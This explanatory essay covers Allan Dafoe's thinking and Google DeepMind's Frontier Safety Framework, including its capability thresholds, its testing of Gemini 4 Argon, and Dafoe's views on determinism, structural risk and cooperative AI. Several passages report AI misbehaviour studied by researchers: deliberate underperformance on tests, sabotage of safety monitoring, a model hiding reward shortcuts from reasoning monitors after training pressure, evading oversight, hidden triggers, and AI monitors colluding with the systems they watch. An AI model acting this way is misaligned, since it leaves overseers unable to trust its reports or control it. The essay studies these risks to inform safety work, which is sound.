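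Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions. For each level, it recommends a standard of security against theft of the model.

| Area | A model reaches the critical level if it… | Security level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
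| Cyberattacks | helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Manipulation (exploratory) | can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm a reasonable expectation | 2+ |
| Faster AI research | has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
| Automated AI research | can do all the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |

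The numbers follow a scale from the research organisation RAND. The plus sign means that Google has added protections to level 2 against disloyal insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups.

For cyberattacks, Google's staff first work out how an attacker might use a model to do severe harm, then build "early warning evaluations" around those scenarios. They give the model extra software and computing time, because attackers may put more effort into drawing out its abilities than a tester would. Because they test only at intervals, they also set an alert threshold slightly below the critical level, to keep a model from passing that level unnoticed between tests.

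When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google estimates how far it is from the critical level, consults outside experts "as needed" and draws up a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. If the critical level looks distant and the risk acceptable, Google may just move the alert threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the cyber alert threshold in 2025. Google reported that the model had not reached the critical level, and responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

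If a model does reach the critical level, Google has to secure its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, because a thief could strip out the safeguards. It also has to make the model hard to misuse through Google's own services. Staff can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how people use it, verify users' identities and pay outsiders to find weaknesses. They then attack these defences themselves, estimate the remaining risk and write a safety case, an argument that the risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must agree before a general release, and staff may revise the case if later incidents undermine it.

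Google may accept weaker security if it matches what other companies apply to similar models. It also considers a release less risky if the public can already use an equally capable model with poorer safeguards. This is sensible for any single release, since holding back one model does little good when attackers can use another. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all, which is the kind of race Dafoe described in 2018. Google DeepMind acknowledges part of this problem, saying that its recommended security levels will be effective only if the whole field adopts them.

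### Designing the tests

Dafoe, Rodriguez, Popa and others co-wrote *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), a paper on how to choose tests of what AI can do in cyberattacks. They started from more than 12,000 real cases, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks. They identified seven typical patterns of attack, divided each into stages, and looked for the stages that take attackers the most resources. A model that removes one of these bottlenecks could allow many more people to attack, while help with a stage that already takes few resources changes little.

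The first version of the paper came with 50 test challenges, ranging from gathering information to developing malware. Early results suggested that the models of the day were unlikely, on their own, to give attackers breakthrough abilities. That finding has become outdated faster than the method. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, presented Google's newest model as state of the art in cybersecurity, and both attackers and defenders can use a model's skill at finding weaknesses.

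Automated challenges like these are the cheapest kind of evaluation, and Dafoe described several more expensive kinds to 80,000 Hours. Testers can have volunteers talk to a model and see whether it persuades them to click on a link that could, in real life, lead to a virus. Trusted users can try the model in their ordinary work. Researchers can also watch whether cybersecurity firms choose to spend time and money on it, which Dafoe called an evaluation "in the wild". This method is the most realistic, but it may reveal a capability only months after the model acquired it.

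Wiblin objected that frameworks of this type depend entirely on the tests, because a dangerous ability that testers fail to draw out triggers none of the safeguards. Dafoe called this a very important observation and gave staged release as the main remedy. Google's own staff use a model first, then a growing group of trusted testers, and only later everyone else. If somebody discovers an ability the tests missed, Google can add safeguards as long as it has kept the weights private, because a company cannot take back weights it has published.

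He also wanted earlier warning than a test can give. For an earlier DeepMind paper, he and his colleagues asked forecasters with strong track records to predict when models would reach particular scores on the tests. Dafoe thought the forecasts were reasonable and the method promising, but said researchers still had to find out how well it worked.

### Four versions in two years

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Wiblin described the six-page document as "kind of a promise" to write fuller commitments the following year. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported that version 2.0, published on 4 February 2025, added measures against models that might trick people into giving up control. Version 2.0 also set out a procedure for releasing models that people could misuse.

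Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* followed on 22 September 2025. According to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, it introduced the threshold for manipulation and widened oversight of models that Google uses internally. The framework's approach to misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, was still "exploratory" and had no explicit criteria for acceptable risk.

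Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, raised the security standard for the three misuse thresholds from level 2 to 2+ and combined misalignment and AI research into one risk area. It also added two "tracked capability levels" for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers weapons, and the other covers a model that understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Such a model could do damage even if it were used only inside the company, so Google has to assess high-risk internal uses as well as public releases.

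### Gemini 4 Argon

Google applied the framework to Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026. It withheld the model from the public at first, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September, in line with the staged release Dafoe had described. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October. It covers each critical and tracked level, and independent testers took part in the testing for all three areas of misuse. For the weapons tests, staff also considered whether the model could detect that it was being tested and deliberately underperform.

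Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in AI research, although AI had automated some components of the work. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Both statements can be true if the help is real but has not yet pushed progress above its earlier rate. The critical level for faster research depends on whether progress has sped up in this way, and Google relies partly on its own measurements to determine that.

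*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it. Google lists monitoring the reasoning a model writes down before it acts among the protections it may add for risky internal uses, but Dragan and Popa also describe an accident that shows how fragile this safeguard is. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so monitoring that reasoning would have wrongly suggested an improvement.

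### Google's record on its promises

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model on 25 March 2025 without a model card, which summarises a model's uses, limits and safety tests. It told the news site TechCrunch that it had not yet published one because the release was experimental, and published the first about three weeks after the release. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the safety commitments it made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Google replied that it was keeping them.

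The May update of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) likewise promised a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available. The policy was consistent, but members of the public could already use the model, so the report should have come first. Calling the model experimental did not make it safer for the people using it. Google did better with Argon, publishing a long safety report within about a month of the restricted release.

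*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI researcher, describes version 3.1 as a meaningful improvement, especially for its earlier thresholds and stronger security. The reviewer's main complaint was that Google still relies on its own judgement. The framework does not specify when outside experts will take part or what information they will receive, whereas Anthropic has promised external review of its risk reports under certain conditions. Google did have outsiders test Argon, but it remains free to decide when to involve them. The reviewer also found the definition of the tracked level for evading oversight vague, and the section on governance thin. That section does not explain who can block a release or what happens when Google's teams disagree, although Dafoe joined the company because he believed that much depends on who takes part in decisions.

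## What does Dafoe believe about catastrophic risk and our power to steer AI?

Dafoe believes that people can steer AI, but that competition leaves them less freedom to do so than they tend to assume. He held this view before he worked on AI. He wrote his master's thesis on technological determinism, the family of views on which technology, or the competition around it, shapes society more than deliberate choice does. Many scholars use the term only to dismiss an opponent, but Dafoe defended a version of the idea in a 2015 paper. He opens the paper by asking who, if anyone, controls technological change.

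In the 80,000 Hours interview released in 2025, Dafoe argued that if technology only opens a door, as opponents of determinism sometimes say, "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Most groups can ignore a new technology at first, but once one group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger, the others have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Over time, only the ways of living that can compete remain, whether or not anybody wanted them. Farming, for instance, probably made the typical person less healthy for thousands of years, and it spread anyway.

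This can work without a war. Governments imagine a defeat and reform before it happens, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing planes. Dafoe admitted that this makes the theory hard to test. When a country modernises in peacetime, a historian can credit either fear of its rivals or its leaders' enthusiasm for modern things.

### Japan's closed door

Dafoe therefore looked for a society that had openly chosen the opposite course, and found Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for some 200 to 250 years. Japan had firearms when their rule began. By Dafoe's account, the government gathered the gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, until the country had lost the skill. Japan could safely do this because the sea made it hard to invade.

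Japan's choice lasted until a stronger country decided to end it. In 1853 Commodore Perry of the United States Navy arrived with steamships to demand trade. He demonstrated his cannon on the shore, gave the Japanese white flags to raise if they wanted him to stop, and said he would return in a year with more ships. About fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration, when a new government under the emperor set out to learn all it could about Western industry.

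Competition does not fully explain the case. *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (2025) points out that China was a large, populous and wealthy country. It faced similar threats, yet fundamental economic change came there about three decades later than in Japan. Foreign navies made it dangerous for both countries not to change, but their leaders' beliefs seem to have affected how long each delayed. Dafoe's theory fits both histories because it predicts only that a society will adopt the technology or lose ground, so it is a better guide to what survives over centuries than to what a government will do next year.

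### Where choice still works

In the 2015 paper, Dafoe argued that determinists and their critics can both be right, at different scales. Researchers who study a single invention closely see people arguing over ideas, because ideas matter at that scale, but patterns across many societies need another explanation. He compared the critics to scientists who know that wind and thrown stones make waves, and who dismiss a colleague for noticing that the water rises whenever the Moon is overhead.

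People also have more choice over technology when their rivals are weak or far away. Dafoe thinks military competition has declined considerably in the modern era, although warnings about national security can still push a government into reform. Early decisions matter more than late ones because existing investments are hard to abandon. An American city built around the car cannot easily become dense and walkable. But Dafoe suspects that people exaggerate how often an early choice decided which technology won. The main ideas behind neural networks, for example, existed long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful, and once it was, somebody was likely to rediscover them.

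The best-known plan for steering technology is "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective inventions relative to dangerous ones. An example would be inventing the seatbelt before the car. Dafoe thinks the idea is very important and says it underlies the whole field of AGI safety, but he doubts that people can often carry it out. They would have to find two workable paths that the market had not already taken, and then foresee where each would lead.

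Safety research has a version of this problem. Researchers worried about AGI helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method also made chatbots much better products, so Dafoe suggested that companies might have developed it a couple of years later without those researchers. He still thinks safety research is a very good bet, but he would direct more of it to problems that the market will not solve in time, such as a future system that hides its real aims.

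### Are citizens being robbed of a choice?

The social constructivists Dafoe argued against studied how inventions came about and found that events were driven by people with interests, ideas and rival plans, many of which led nowhere, rather than by technology itself. The bicycle, for example, could have looked different. On this view, a manager who says "we have no choice" is making a choice and refusing to answer for it. Dotson (2015) treats the antidemocratic slant of technological determinism as well established among such scholars, and studies how people come to believe that a technology is unavoidable.

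Critics make the same charge about AGI. In Dafoe's summary, they object that talk of AGI as bound to arrive with particular properties "deprives citizens of agency to reimagine what it could be". The charge is strongest when believing that AGI is inevitable helps bring it about. If investors, engineers and legislators all think that somebody will build AGI whatever they do, the investors fund it, the engineers help build it and the legislators don't intervene. AGI then arrives as they expected, but that doesn't show they were unable to stop it.

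Dafoe replied that people who want to shape history are badly served by "a naive model of what's possible". He said they should put their effort where it will have a lasting effect, not where the system will cancel it out. This is good advice for a single company or country thinking of giving up AI alone, since Japan tried something similar, but it doesn't settle who decides which model is naive. Dafoe works for a company that is trying to build AGI, so citizens may reasonably want to hear other views on that question.

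Dafoe has warned that loose talk of an arms race can help start one, a point that also helps his critics. He told Wiblin and Harris in 2018 that some of this talk was really about companies competing for staff. Even Putin's line about ruling the world got much more attention than his accompanying remark that a race would be dangerous and that Russia would therefore share its AI. Dafoe preferred Demis Hassabis's term, "coordination problem". If careless talk can start a race, confident talk about AGI can presumably speed up AGI, and Dafoe's reply offers no way to tell an accurate forecast from a self-fulfilling one.

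The theory allows for cooperation between rivals, since the pressure comes from competition and an agreement can reduce it. Dafoe said in 2018 that the world "almost" got strong international control of nuclear technology after the Second World War. He largely blamed Stalin for the failure and did not think it proved that such control was impossible.

The argument has since reached ordinary politics. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* discusses US Senator Bernie Sanders's October 2025 video lecture, "AI could wipe out the working class". The essay is about which warnings about a technology people act on and which they ignore.

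### Accidents, misuse and structure

If competition can push careful people into dangerous decisions, some disasters will happen even though nobody meant harm and no machine malfunctioned. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, called these dangers structural risks and distinguished them from accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. In misuse, somebody uses a system to do harm, for example by faking a voice to trick people out of their passwords. Structural risk comes from the way a technology changes the situation in which people compete.

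Their example of structural risk is the railway before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. According to a prominent but disputed interpretation, this helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains ran as designed, and the generals used them for a purpose everyone considered legitimate.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe test whether a risk is structural by asking what would change if one person had behaved better. A more careful engineer might prevent an accident, but in a structural case somebody else would soon face the same pressure. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep is more useful than asking what set it off.

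Many apparent accidents have structural causes. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad compared with its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

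The Uber case also shows a weakness of the scheme, since the crash fits at least two of the categories. Most disasters mix bad incentives with incompetence or ill will, and nobody has a rule for deciding which dominates. Dafoe later told 80,000 Hours that structure lies "upstream" of accidents and misuse, making each more or less likely, rather than forming a separate category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which draws mostly on Zwetsloot's and Dafoe's work, similarly argues that a simple split between accidents and misuse misses a great deal. Thinking about structure this way helps people remember to look for causes further back, but it can't be used to work out what share of the total risk is structural.

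It also limits what an AI company can find out by testing its own models. Speaking as a DeepMind employee, Dafoe said that no test of a railway would have revealed its effect on the outbreak of war. The Frontier Safety Framework has the same limitation. Dafoe thinks that structural risks usually need a response from government, or from several governments if the risk crosses borders.

### Danger without superintelligence

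Dafoe argued that the AI of 2017 could already create extreme risks if people simply added more data, sensors and computing power. He was answering the many people in 2018 who thought advanced AI was too far off to worry about. He warned Wiblin and Harris about unemployment, inequality, surveillance, autonomous weapons and a less stable nuclear balance. He also warned them of a world in which a few AI companies dominate and governments protect their national champions and turn away from free trade.

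A country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack has little reason to strike first. Most of that ability comes from missiles on submarines and mobile launchers, because an enemy cannot find them. AI could reveal where most of them are by combining data from satellite images, undersea sensors and even social media. Hypersonic missiles would also leave less time to decide how to respond. A government that feared losing its weapons might then launch them early in a crisis, even if it did not want war.

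Dafoe called these outcomes "plausible" but did not estimate their probabilities. A year later, he and Zwetsloot wrote that it remained to be seen how plausible the nuclear scenario was. His examples weaken the objection that his field depends on science fiction, but they give no reason to expect superintelligence soon.

### Who should work on it

Risks this varied need many kinds of expertise. In a 2020 essay on the field's theory of impact, Dafoe argued that much of the value of research comes from the people it trains, more than from the papers. Nobody can predict which decision about AI will matter most, so it helps to have experts ready to advise when it arises.

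Dafoe developed the case for a broad field in his chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. He recommended "scalable governance", meaning work on today's problems that will also help with extreme ones later, and warned against treating AI ethics and AI safety as opposed to each other. He also widened the first of the 2018 agenda's four catastrophic risks from lasting totalitarianism to "inequality, turbulence, and authoritarianism", which includes job losses and political polarisation.

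Dafoe described three ways of looking at AI, each suggesting different historical cases to learn from. As a general-purpose technology, like electricity, AI should make the world richer while ruining some groups, and those who expect to lose may resist it. As an information technology, it is expensive to develop and cheap to copy, which favours a few large firms but can also bring good services to almost everybody.

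Dafoe's last and least familiar comparison is with bureaucracies, markets and military staffs, which he counts as "intelligence technologies" because they solve problems that one person could not. They also slip out of control. The agenda gives Volkswagen as an example, and President Kennedy struggled with his own generals during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Dafoe therefore wants social scientists to work alongside engineers on controlling AI.

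He then asked whether existing institutions fit the problems. Road safety agencies could probably adapt to self-driving cars. Social media moderation is harder because the public disagrees about what counts as good moderation. Rivalry between great powers is among the hardest cases. Dafoe wrote that strong global institutions for powerful AI would have no historical parallel, but that the world may eventually need them.

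### Cooperative AI

Institutions might be easier to build if AI helped people reach agreements. Cooperative AI is research on making AI systems that can cooperate and can help people and institutions cooperate. Dafoe and several co-authors argued for it in a 2020 paper. He later explained to 80,000 Hours why he ranks it close to alignment, the work of making an AI system do what its operator intends.

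Dafoe imagined two worlds. In one, researchers have completely solved alignment, but the great powers remain hostile. Each has powerful AI that serves it faithfully, and they could still fight a catastrophic war. In the other, alignment is only 90% solved, but humanity is well coordinated and uses AI only where it is safe. Dafoe therefore called global coordination "almost a necessary and sufficient condition" for a good outcome, much as he had in 2018. The second world is less safe than it sounds, because people would have to know where the reliable 90% ends, and a system that hid its aims could mislead them just as easily if they were well coordinated.

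The case for cooperative machines also requires more than showing that coordination is valuable. Dafoe's main argument is that bargaining often fails for reasons that AI might remove. Negotiators hide what they want because the other side could exploit it. Two AI delegates could instead bargain inside a sealed system that releases only a proposed deal, or a notice that they found none, so neither side would learn the other's secrets.

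Other deals fail because the parties can't trust each other to keep their word. Dafoe credited the researcher Carl Shulman with the most compelling solution he had heard, in which two rival AI systems jointly build a third that both can verify is fair, and then let it decide. Nobody can do this yet. Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" is a more modest, existing example that uses language models to draft statements of common ground between people who disagree about policy. Its developers reported that it did this better than the human mediators they had hired.

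Wiblin objected that useful AI will learn to cooperate anyway, and that chatbots already seem very nice. Dafoe replied that being nice is different from being skilled at cooperation. Someone selling a house wants an agent that is loyal to the seller and good at closing deals, not one that is generous to the buyer. Dafoe also doubted that AI systems would find it easy to trust one another. People share a biology and can usually guess what others want, while an AI system might have strange goals, or a hidden trigger that completely changes its behaviour. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which Dafoe helped found, promotes research on these skills. The foundation has found it especially useful to support shared tests that let developers compare their systems.

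Skill at cooperating can also do harm. Price-fixing companies, criminal gangs and students cheating in an exam all cooperate. AI systems that cooperated well with one another might leave out slower humans or collude against their owners. One safety method uses some AI systems to watch others, which works only if the watchers do not collude with them. Dafoe called the risk of collusion probably one of the biggest downsides of the programme. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers known for their warnings about superintelligence, oppose the programme's approach. As Dafoe described their view, AI would be safer if it became brilliant at something like materials science but remained socially simple, because people could manage it more easily.

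Dafoe thinks that more cooperation does more good than harm, as trade does, but wants researchers to test that belief before relying on it. Trade helps nearly everyone because nearly everyone has something to offer, so the comparison doesn't cover those who have nothing to offer. Wiblin brought up farm animals, which cannot bargain and have suffered greatly from human cooperation, and Dafoe agreed that this might be a warning for humans in a world of much more capable machines. Tools that help people agree, such as the Habermas Machine, avoid most of this danger. The case for making AI systems better at dealing with each other is weaker until somebody can show how to prevent collusion.

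### AGI and how soon

Asked in 2018 how much time was left, Dafoe said that "basically, we don't know". He gave Wiblin and Harris several reasons to expect surprises. AI played the Atari game *Frostbite* so badly until the middle of 2015 that its record suggested it would reach human level between 2050 and 2100, but it did so by the end of the year. The first AGI could also spread very fast, because training a system took roughly a million to a hundred million times as much computing power as running it. A developer who had just trained one might have enough computers to run ten million copies.

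He also speculated that many abilities might depend on one common factor, and would follow once researchers found it. Language models support this somewhat. Dafoe observed in the later interview that the best model for writing poetry was often also the best for history or email, because lessons from one subject help with others.

His Handbook chapter cites a survey in which machine learning researchers gave broadly human-level AI an 8% chance within one decade, 22% within two, and more than 50% by 2060. He made a more specific forecast in the second 80,000 Hours interview, in autumn 2024. Google's first Gemini model had scored only between 1 and 2 out of 5 for cyberattack skills, but Dafoe could imagine "quite significant" abilities within 6 to 18 months. The cyber alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro came the following year.

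In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe built the field around "transformative AI", a term he deliberately made broad enough to cover narrow systems. By 2024 he considered the term inadequate because a narrow system can transform the world without being generally intelligent. He now prefers "AGI", meaning AI that is better than skilled humans at most tasks. The term covers many possible systems with different strengths, and he thinks it matters which of them people build and which abilities come first. This partly answers the complaint that talk of AGI closes off alternatives, although all of these systems are still AGI.

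### Rules for companies

Dafoe gave his views on determinism, cooperation and AGI in a personal capacity, but on regulation he spoke for DeepMind, and at times explicitly for Google. Wiblin said to him that AI companies claim to want binding rules but never support a particular law that would burden them much. Dafoe answered that Google had taken its voluntary commitments to the White House very seriously, that its safety framework was not "cheap talk" and could develop into regulation, and that the company was helping to work out the European Union's code of practice. The first two are promises Google made for itself and the third is part of a law already in force, so none is an example of Google asking for a new restriction, which is what Wiblin wanted to hear about.

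He was more specific about publishing a model's weights, which helps scientists but cannot be undone. Google therefore releases many of its systems openly but keeps its most capable models closed, a policy that also protects its business.

Secrecy only delays the spread of a capability, because training gets cheaper. Dafoe cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which cuts training costs roughly tenfold in two years. A model that costs $100 million to train would cost $10 million after two years and $1 million after four. He hoped that responsible developers would stay ahead and use the best models to defend everyone against misuse of older ones. This might work for software, where a defender can quickly fix a flaw. He was less hopeful about biological weapons, because much harm would occur before a vaccine reached most people,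 even if the defenders had the better model.
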